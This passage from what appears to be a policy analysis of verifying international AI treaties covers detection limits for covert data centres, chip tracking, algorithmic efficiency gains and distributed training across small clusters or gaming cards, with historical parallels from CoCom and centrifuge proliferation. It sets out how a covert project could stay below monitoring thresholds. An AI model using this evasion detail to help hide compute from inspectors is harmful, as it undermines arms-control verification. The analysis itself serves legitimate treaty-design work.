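| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Large hospitals, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
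| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | Millions of mid-size businesses |

The only direct test of this limit comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

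Four misses are too few to show the size below which detection fails. A classifier that could find half of all small data centres would miss four in a row one time in 16. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the threshold could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would give analysts 1,000 false alarms to check.

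Electricity records can help narrow the list. Most businesses use much less power at night, while a data centre's use is high and nearly constant. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, and most have nothing to do with a covert AI project. If the threshold is lowered to 100 kW, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, before counting any other kind of business. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10 GW.

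A constant 10 MW load is therefore a reason to look at a building, but it does not show what is inside. Utility records are most useful together with satellite images, because a building that looks like a warehouse should not use as much electricity as a paper mill. However, outsiders can see the records only if the utility cooperates, and the records cover only power from the grid.

All these limits assume that nobody is hiding the data centre. With deliberate concealment, a larger one can go undetected, perhaps up to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e.

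### How much computing outsiders have located

Epoch AI's public list of AI data centres gives some idea of what outsiders can find without secret intelligence. By late November 2026, it covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. In September, its estimate was 44%, across 86 sites.

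More than half of the world's AI computing is therefore probably in buildings that are not on the list, although hardly any of their owners are hiding them. Epoch AI prioritises large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of the sites it lists are in the United States. It warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. It usually learns of a site from company announcements, which a covert project would not make, or from news reports or earlier research. It then uses satellite images to locate and measure the site.

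Sales records are more useful for identifying who owns AI chips than for finding where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown buyers.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more research, and they treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is too high to be very reassuring. A single secret owner is unlikely to have all of these chips, but 1% of them would be enough for a cluster of 10,000.

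*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a data centre contains many specialised components besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those components could also reveal a hidden data centre. However, a supplier often knows only the first buyer. Nvidia, for example, could not account for about 50,000 of the processors that Megaspeed had imported.

### What outsiders could learn about Horinger

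Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia shows how much analysts can find out about a site once they know where it is. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. Those in the northern zone had few cooling towers, so they probably contain no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

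Analysts could also estimate when each building started operating. In some images, the cooling fans had coloured smears, which appear when the blades move while the satellite is recording different colours. Other images showed water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* concludes from these signs that one building was operating by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. Epoch AI expected the fourth to open in December, based on a local government notice.

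The images did not show the chips, so Epoch AI had to estimate their type and number. It first reduced its power estimate because only about 76% of server racks in the area were reportedly in use. It then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. On this basis, it estimated that the three working buildings held 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together use 170 MW and equal 81,000 H100e. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

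If Epoch AI were wrong about the type of chip, the true number could be even further from its estimate. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the known data centre with the most computing power, gets about 1.1 million H100e from 946 MW. Chips that efficient would provide about 200,000 H100e at Horinger, and the buildings would look the same from above.

It can also be hard to tell who is using a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another data centre in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100e and 221 MW of IT power. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China and nobody seems to be hiding it, yet Epoch AI says only that the chips there "possibly" belong to ByteDance.

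### What intelligence and inspections add

According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. A satellite could have photographed the building, but it could not have identified the chips or the model they were training.

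Arab News reported that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment. The claim is plausible, because DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia, but other governments had no way to verify the claim. A country that accuses another of breaking a treaty may face the same difficulty, since it might have to expose its source to persuade others.

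More evidence that Blackwell chips had reached China came out in November, when Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of them in Chinese models. Researchers can find such traces without locating a data centre, but they need access to the model, which a covert project would be unlikely to give them.

The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that equipment at a site called the Yangtze River Delta Project included an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack. No satellite image would have revealed the rack, whose 72 chips provide about 180 H100e and use roughly 150 kW.

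Whistleblowers can expose a data centre of any size, but fewer people know about a small one. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is 63% if 100 people know and under 10% if ten do. Rewards and protection for whistleblowers would raise these chances, while the threat of severe punishment would lower them.

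Technical intelligence is a less promising way to search. When a cluster trains a model, most of the distinctive traffic between its chips stays inside the building, so someone monitoring outside connections would see little of it. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but somebody has to place them near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion.

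Inspectors can determine what a building contains. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips, check their identifiers and compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need. Unexplained use could indicate undeclared chips, though the comparison is difficult if a site mixes old and new chips or also runs ordinary servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that inspectors could check declared data centres for hidden rooms.

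But inspectors need to know where to go, and governments will not want them in data centres that run classified networks. The other methods are therefore most useful for producing a short list of sites to visit. They do not have to be very reliable individually if they fail for different reasons. If satellite images, electricity records and informants each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a site, the site would escape all three only one time in eight.

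### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. A data centre with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such data centres might be able to train a large model together. AI chips' performance per watt has been improving by about 1.6 times a year. After three years at that rate, a cluster with the same computing power would need about 1.5 MW.

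Inspectors who search for data centres will also visit many sites that have no AI chips. In 2024, data centres used more than 80% of their electricity for work unrelated to AI. Chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate, and inspectors could track each one from the few fabs that make them.

Tracking also leaves less to search for. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if inspectors control all new chips, they have to find hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

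This argument is weaker for states that make their own chips than for those that import them. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, or about 80,000 H100e, in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. It intends to use them to run models, not train them. Huawei can supply the chips without exporting them, so no customs office or foreign manufacturer would have a record of the delivery. Outsiders know about the plan because people familiar with it spoke to Bloomberg.

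Inspectors could still track these chips if China let them into its fabs. Otherwise, foreign analysts have to estimate how many chips Huawei makes and then search for them building by building. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and calculate that Horinger had used about 11% of them. A state that makes its own chips and keeps inspectors out can also keep adding chips to hidden sites, so analysts have to keep searching.

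The search gets harder as legitimate data centres multiply. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that computing capacity in Inner Mongolia nearly quadrupled in less than two years. At that rate of growth, an analyst would see nothing unusual in a new data centre there.

Chinese chips use more power for the same computing performance, so a 10 MW data centre with Horinger's estimated efficiency would provide only about 4,800 H100e, compared with about 12,000 for one as efficient as Colossus 2. Searching for buildings therefore works best against a state that relies on its own weaker chips, which is also the case where chip tracking is least useful. But China also has restricted Nvidia chips, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total for those chips at more than 1.5 GW.

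## How falling compute needs shrink what must be found

Outsiders can usually find an undeclared data centre that holds 10,000 H100e or more. Whether that protects an agreement depends on how many chips a country needs to break it. That number falls every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A country's stock of hidden chips also shrinks as chips fail, unless a hidden fab replaces them.

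### From a threshold to a number of chips

Most proposals set the compute threshold as the total number of operations in a training run:

training FLOP = chips × FLOP per second × utilisation × time

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves in practice; the rest of the time, it is waiting for data. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Completing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time therefore takes about 290 H100s, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 290,000.

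Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals from 2025: MIRI's draft treaty, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Bans training above | H100s needed for 100 days | Share of the 10,000-chip detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 3% |
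| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 29% |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 29 times the limit |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 29 times the limit |

Satellites would probably reveal a cluster large enough to break either of the 10²⁷ limits in 100 days, but miss one that could break only the lower limits in that time. A project that ran for longer would need fewer chips. With 10,000 H100s, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days and 10²⁷ in about eight years. The proposals therefore limit cluster size too. Miotti and colleagues would ban any cluster faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s, while Aguirre's cap is ten times higher. MIRI would allow only clusters of up to 16 H100e outside declared data centres, and a cluster of that size would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

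A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, just below the detection limit, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used that much compute was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The largest training runs have probably passed that level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

These chip counts may be too high. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 27 million H100e could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, three times what the formula gives with the values above. Lower-precision arithmetic could explain much of the gap, because an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

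### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed to reach a given capability. The traditional estimate, a factor of about three a year, comes from studies of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds a factor of about three, based on the falling price of running models after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds about 3.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pooled four estimates in October, concludes that measurements from training and from running models agree once the effect of hardware is removed.

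Other recent estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho puts the rate at about ten times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. His estimate includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, MIRI's Aaron Scher tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each benchmark score, and measured how fast it fell between 2023 and 2025. He got 16 or 60 times a year, depending on how he averaged the scores. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20, with a range of 2 to 200.

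One of Scher's examples is the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B. It outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, seven and a half months after that model came out. Training it took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would be legal under MIRI's limit.

Scher's method is fragile, as a commenter on his post pointed out. Individual results ranged from almost no progress to a factor of more than 19,000 a year. Newer developers may also train for the benchmarks, and newer models often reason for longer before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about ten from a similar method but describes the result as unreliable. The same commenter nevertheless agreed with Scher that three is too low for catching up with existing models.

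Catching up is easier than leading, partly because developers can use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A covert project could use distillation to approach the best model it had access to, but would need other methods to go much further. The higher rates are therefore a better guide to how quickly a country could match existing AI, and the lower rates to how quickly it could surpass existing AI.

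Chips also do more work for each unit of electricity. If performance per watt improves by 1.6 times a year and algorithms by three, the power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 4.8 a year. A 100 MW requirement then falls to 10 MW, the limit of reliable satellite detection, in log 10 / log 4.8 years, or about 18 months. The last column below leaves out energy efficiency and shows how many H100e would be enough after three years for a capability that takes 290,000 today:

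| Algorithmic gain per year | Basis | Time from 100 MW to 10 MW | H100e needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's range | 24 months | 36,000 |
| 3 times | Pretraining studies | 18 months | 11,000 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 10 months | 290 |
| 20 times | Scher's overall view | 8 months | 36 |

The bottom two rows assume that very fast progress continues for three years, which is uncertain. The assumed improvement in energy efficiency may also be too high. An H100 server uses about 1.3 kW per H100e, and Nvidia's GB300 rack, which came out about three years later, uses about 0.8 kW. Efficiency therefore improved by only about 1.15 times a year for 8-bit arithmetic, though it improved more for 4-bit. At the 8-bit rate, the 18 months become 22, but errors in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress would change the result far more.

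### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

These calculations are for a fixed capability, such as matching a model that exists today, but openly operating developers keep building better models. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the leaders' training runs become 15 times more effective each year, while those on a hidden cluster with a constant number of chips become only three times more effective. After three years, the hidden cluster's runs are 27 times more effective than at the start, but the gap between them and the leaders' runs has grown by a factor of 125.

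That growing gap is reassuring if other countries mainly fear losing a military advantage. It is less reassuring if the danger starts at a fixed level of capability, such as when a model can help someone make a biological weapon or can do AI research without people. More countries and companies will also reach any fixed level over time. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

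If a treaty halts AI development, the leaders stop advancing and a covert project can catch up, so the treaty's members would have to slow research as well. MIRI cites early evidence that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s, so the chip limits in its proposed treaty would by themselves stop only about a third of such innovations. Scher guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped. MIRI's treaty would also have inspectors check the code of any monitored training run above 10²² FLOP for unapproved techniques, which would make new ideas harder to test at scale.

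*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower algorithmic progress in small clusters. It found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and someone with few chips would have gained much less from them. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the study extrapolated to 10²³.

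*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* calculates that if growth in compute halves, growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete also halves. Its model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more chips, which is a large assumption because leading developers are trying to automate their research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do their work.

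### How many chips would stay hidden

Scher guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring. If so, 10,000 could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and 500,000 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months, so MIRI's treaty cannot physically prevent every illegal training run. The low limit still provides a margin, because models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP already exist and MIRI would let people keep using them. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match those models about four years from now if algorithms improved threefold each year, or two years from now if they improved tenfold.

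How long the hidden chips remain useful depends partly on how quickly they fail. Scher knows of no good estimate. A commenter on another proposal said chips last about five years, but gave no source. IFP, an American think tank, finds that developers have used earlier generations of AI chips to train leading models for roughly four years. Those developers may have replaced their chips because better ones were available. A covert project would have reason to keep old chips running longer.

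Suppose that a state hides 100,000 H100e when an agreement begins, and that the chips last five years on average and fail at a constant rate. In one case, it cannot get any more. In the other, a hidden fab adds 100,000 H100e a year, a little over half of what a line processing 1,500 wafers a month could provide with SMIC's technology. With N₀ for the initial stock, L for the average lifetime and P for annual production, the number of chips after t years is:

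fixed stock = N₀ × e^(−t/L)

stock with a fab = N₀ × e^(−t/L) + P × L × (1 − e^(−t/L))

| Years after the agreement | Fixed stock | Stock with a fab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 67,000 | 232,000 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 37,000 | 353,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 14,000 | 446,000 | 33 |

The fixed stock eventually disappears, while the stock supplied by a fab approaches P × L, or 500,000 H100e, and stays there for as long as the fab runs. If the state has a fab, the number of chips it hid at the start hardly matters after ten years. An inspector who finds half of the initial stock therefore halves the problem if there is no fab, but barely reduces it if there is one.

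But a shrinking stock of chips can become more dangerous. If chips last five years on average, the state loses about 18% of them a year, so gains in algorithmic efficiency of more than 22% a year outweigh the losses. If research restrictions limit those gains to a factor of 1.5 a year, the 37,000 chips left after five years can do as much as 280,000 could at the start. MIRI's argument that hidden chips burn out is reassuring only if its research restrictions work extremely well.

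A hidden fab also matters more when those restrictions succeed in slowing algorithmic progress. After five years, the fab gives the state about ten times as many chips as it would otherwise have. Better algorithms alone would provide the same advantage in about two years if efficiency tripled annually, but would take almost six if it rose by a factor of 1.5 a year. The spread of chipmaking therefore does the most damage to the agreements that are otherwise most successful, because it gives a covert project another way to grow.

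### The covert project in AI 2040: Plan A

AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, includes the most detailed attempt to estimate what a hidden stock of chips could achieve. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, raise the permitted level of AI capability together, and delay superintelligence until 2040. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about the scenario, its lead author Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

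Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team behind it thinks the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. He says the team calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the scenario itself, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e in 2029, out of about 200 million worldwide. That is 0.25% of the total, whereas 1.5% would be three million, so the two percentages are for quite different projects.

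The authors expect a covert project to progress slowly, mainly because computing power drives AI research and the project would have very little of it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a separate model from November, allows a rough check. It assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, so a project with a hundredth of the compute moves at a tenth of the speed. In the model, research at full speed takes about 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in every science.

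If half of the world's 200 million H100e were doing research, a project with 500,000 would have a 200th of that compute. It would move about 14 times more slowly and take 21 years. A project with three million H100e would take about nine years. Both projects would take longer if their hidden chips wore out. The open developers' compute also doubles every six months in the model, which would lengthen both times further. "More than a decade" is therefore plausible for the smaller project and less certain for the larger one.

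These times assume that the covert project has to make its own algorithmic progress. A critic of Plan A, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, objects that researchers could discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A would make any such discovery easy to copy, because it requires companies to publish their algorithmic research. The critic would restrict publication and let only cleared researchers see advanced work.

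The authors reply that compulsory publication gives companies less reason to invest in new algorithms, since competitors could use them immediately. Under the plan, regulators would also slow algorithmic progress directly, so that most improvement comes from adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy. According to another commenter, one of the authors has since conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Secrecy also has a weakness, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient method, each could run it without telling the other.

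The objection is strong because small differences in the annual rate compound into large ones over a decade. A gain of 1.5 times a year compounds to a factor of 58 in ten years, and a gain of three times a year to 59,000. One of the authors imagines that a covert project with 100,000 chips might achieve a factor of 10 to 100 during the 2030s. That would leave it a few years from automating AI research, in a version of the plan where governments have dismantled the chip industry. He adds that their modelling does not clearly settle the question. Alexander himself thinks that an agreement between countries that distrust each other becomes impossible once a university's computers are enough to train dangerous AI.

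### Many small sites and gaming cards

The calculations so far assume that a covert project trains its model in one place. If it can split the work across sites, inspectors have to find much smaller clusters. Under MIRI's rules, a cluster of 16 H100e is too small to require monitoring, but 19 such clusters working together could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

Communication is the main difficulty. In ordinary training, chips combine what they have learned after every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each exchange involves about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. That takes 19 minutes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, while calculating the step may take only ten seconds. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train separately for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With an exchange every 500 steps, the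 chips calculate for 83 minutes between exchanges, and the sites can send data during that time.

Charles and colleagues found in 2025 that DiLoCo's performance stays predictable as models grow. Douillard and colleagues published a version in 2026 designed to keep working when some machines fail. Barnett cites both as evidence that frontier companies continue to publish research on distributed training. He also cites Lidin and colleagues' Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters that independent participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is almost half of MIRI's limit but only about a 200th of 10²⁶ FLOP.

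Covenant-72B shows that distance between sites would not by itself prevent a violation of the lowest proposed limit, but it was a public project, so its participants had no need to disguise their traffic or purchases. Nobody has publicly trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP this way, and a project on that scale would need about 1,800 clusters of 16 H100s for 100 days, even with no loss of efficiency. Each extra site also adds people who might reveal the project and equipment that might break.

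Gaming cards are slower but much harder to track, because so many people own them. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in 2025, has about a fifth of the 16-bit speed of an H100, and 32 GB of memory compared with the H100's 80 GB. On paper, about 1,400 of them could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, but in practice it would take more because they exchange data slowly. They are better suited to reinforcement learning, where many machines can generate answers independently and a few use the results to update the model. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, using many types of machine that outside participants provided.

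Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, though they expect distributed training to make these chips more useful. Scher thinks inspectors would easily detect a project that bought up gaming cards and modified them for AI. That is probably right for the 1.4 million cards a 10²⁷ run would need, but 1,400 cards would not stand out in a market that sells millions a year.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments limit how much data monitored chips can exchange with the outside. A group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal connections but have only enough outside bandwidth to send users their answers, which is far too little for training. This would prevent declared data centres from joining a distributed run but would not affect hidden chips. For those, Barnett discusses limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips they can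 contain, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A site in the DiLoCo example would send about 2.4 TB a day, which a competent adversary might be able to disguise.

Memory limits would be the most useful of these, because a cluster has to hold the model it is training. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory together, and conventional training takes about 16 bytes per parameter. They can therefore train a model with at most about 80 billion parameters, unless the developer splits the model across sites or moves data in and out of slower memory.

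Running a finished model takes much less memory than training one. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the leading open models take up about 1 TB, which would just fit in the memory of the same 16 chips. A state that stole a dangerous model could therefore run it on a cluster too small for MIRI's treaty to monitor.

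## Earlier attempts to contain a technology, from Soviet chips to uranium centrifuges

American controls on AI chips are only four years old, so they are little evidence of how such controls hold up over decades. Two older attempts lasted much longer. From 1949 the United States and its allies kept advanced electronics from the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet chip industry never caught up. They also tried to limit the spread of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but at least twenty countries had built or acquired them by 2012, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012). Most of the difference in outcomes comes from how many scarce inputs each technology needs and how quickly it goes out of date.

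### The embargo on Soviet electronics

Western governments ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris. It had no founding treaty, and by the end it had 17 members, including Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Members agreed on lists of goods that none would sell to communist countries without the others' consent, so each could veto another's exports. The lists included advanced computers, chips and the machines that make them.

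The Soviet Union responded mainly by copying. In the 1960s Soviet officials told engineers at Zelenograd, a new city for chipmaking near Moscow, to reproduce American chips instead of designing their own. Officials later chose to clone IBM's System/360 computers, first delivered in 1965. The first Soviet-bloc versions appeared in the early 1970s.

The KGB also had officers who specialised in stealing Western technology. Western governments learned the scale of the theft in 1981, when one of these officers, Vladimir Vetrov, began passing thousands of documents to French intelligence. In 1985 the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc had obtained more than 2,000 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, about 800 of them for lithography and etching.

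Western estimates in the 1980s generally put Soviet chips five to ten years behind. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a chip five years behind has less than a fifth as many. Copying made a lag almost inevitable, because Soviet engineers needed years to reproduce each chip, and by then American companies had moved on. Smuggled machines came without spare parts or technicians, and Soviet chemicals and silicon were often too impure. Soviet chipmakers also sold mostly to the armed forces, so they never got the practice that a large consumer market gave their American and Japanese rivals.

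CoCom caused only some of these problems. The Soviet Union also made poor cars and washing machines, which no embargo covered. Despite the lag, it made enough chips for its missiles, aircraft and spacecraft.

East Germany shows how expensive self-sufficiency in chips could be. In September 1988 its engineers presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a prototype one-megabit memory chip, a type that Japanese companies were already mass-producing. A year later the head of state planning, Gerhard Schürer, reported that a simpler 256-kilobit chip cost 534 East German marks to make, while the world price was 4 to 5 West German marks. At the state's internal exchange rate of about 4.4 East German marks to one West German mark, the chip cost around 27 times the world price. That was ruinous for a country that wanted to export electronics, but a government that needed only a few thousand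 chips for a secret project could afford it.

The Soviet failure is weak evidence that China will fail too, because China could buy many of its machines legally and has a huge home market.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machine tools. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The licence applications described much simpler equipment, and Japanese officials approved the sale.

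Hitori Kumagai, a former employee of a trading company involved in the sale, wrote to CoCom about it in December 1985, about two years after the machines reached Leningrad. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and initially accepted its denial. The affair became public only in 1987, after the American government pressed Tokyo and Oslo to investigate. Norwegian police then found that companies in several other CoCom countries had made similar sales since the 1970s.

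American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. The size of that effect is disputed, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years, but nobody could recover the machines.

Huawei's purchases from TSMC followed a similar pattern. In both cases a company in a friendly country made the sale, the paperwork was false, and governments found out after delivery. CoCom's members could punish the sellers, which probably deterred others, but a handful of machines was enough to do the damage. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is weaker. Each member decides its own exports, and because items are added to the control lists by consensus, Russia, a member, can block additions. The United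 States has therefore had to negotiate its chip controls separately with the Netherlands and Japan.

### Why a centrifuge plant is small

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and weapons usually need more than 90%. A gas centrifuge is a hollow tube that spins a uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, so operators can draw off gas that is slightly richer in uranium-235 and feed it to the next machine.

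Physics Today (2008) explains why centrifuge plants are so much easier to hide than plants that use gaseous diffusion, the older method. One stage of centrifuges raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, compared with at most 1.004 for diffusion. Even early centrifuges can reach weapons grade in 30 to 40 stages, whereas diffusion takes thousands, each with its own compressor. A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 W per square metre of floor, while a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 W, similar to a restaurant, so infrared cameras cannot pick it out. Its pipes work below atmospheric pressure and leak very little, and instruments cannot detect what escapes from more than a few kilometres away.

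American officials understood this early. *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964), a secret study for the Atomic Energy Commission, considered a plant making 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one weapon. It estimated that the plant would cover at most three-quarters of an acre (about 3,000 m²) and use 0.5 to 8.4 MW, depending on the type of centrifuge, and concluded that concealing the building "should present no problems".

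Washington tried to make centrifuge technology secret again in 1960, but it was too late because foreigners already had it. The key advances had come from the Soviet Union, where Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, had helped develop a simple and reliable centrifuge. After his release he reproduced it at the University of Virginia, and his unclassified report circulated abroad. According to *Zippe's Centrifuges*, the new secrecy rules restricted American scientists while Europeans carried on.

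### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, where his plant produced the uranium for the country's first bomb. He then sold parts and blueprints to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Physics Today reports that Iraq turned him down because it feared a sting.

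According to Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the centrifuge plans that Khan took and later sold were incomplete, and they were for a complicated design that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions, so buyers had to work this out themselves. Pakistan took six years to finish its version, while countries that designed their own simpler machines took an average of two.

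The network also made its customers easier to detect. They all needed the same unusual parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. Montgomery says American and British agencies were aware of the shipments to Libya by 2000. In 2003 they intercepted a ship, the BBC China, after tracking its cargo of centrifuge parts from the factory. Libya gave up its programme soon afterwards.

### Kemp's case against supply controls

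Khan's customers could be caught because they bought abroad. But R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the State Department, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He reasoned that "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014) while the industrial abilities of states have grown.

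Kemp's team studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was a real barrier at first, but that this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Australia's programme, for example, started with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.
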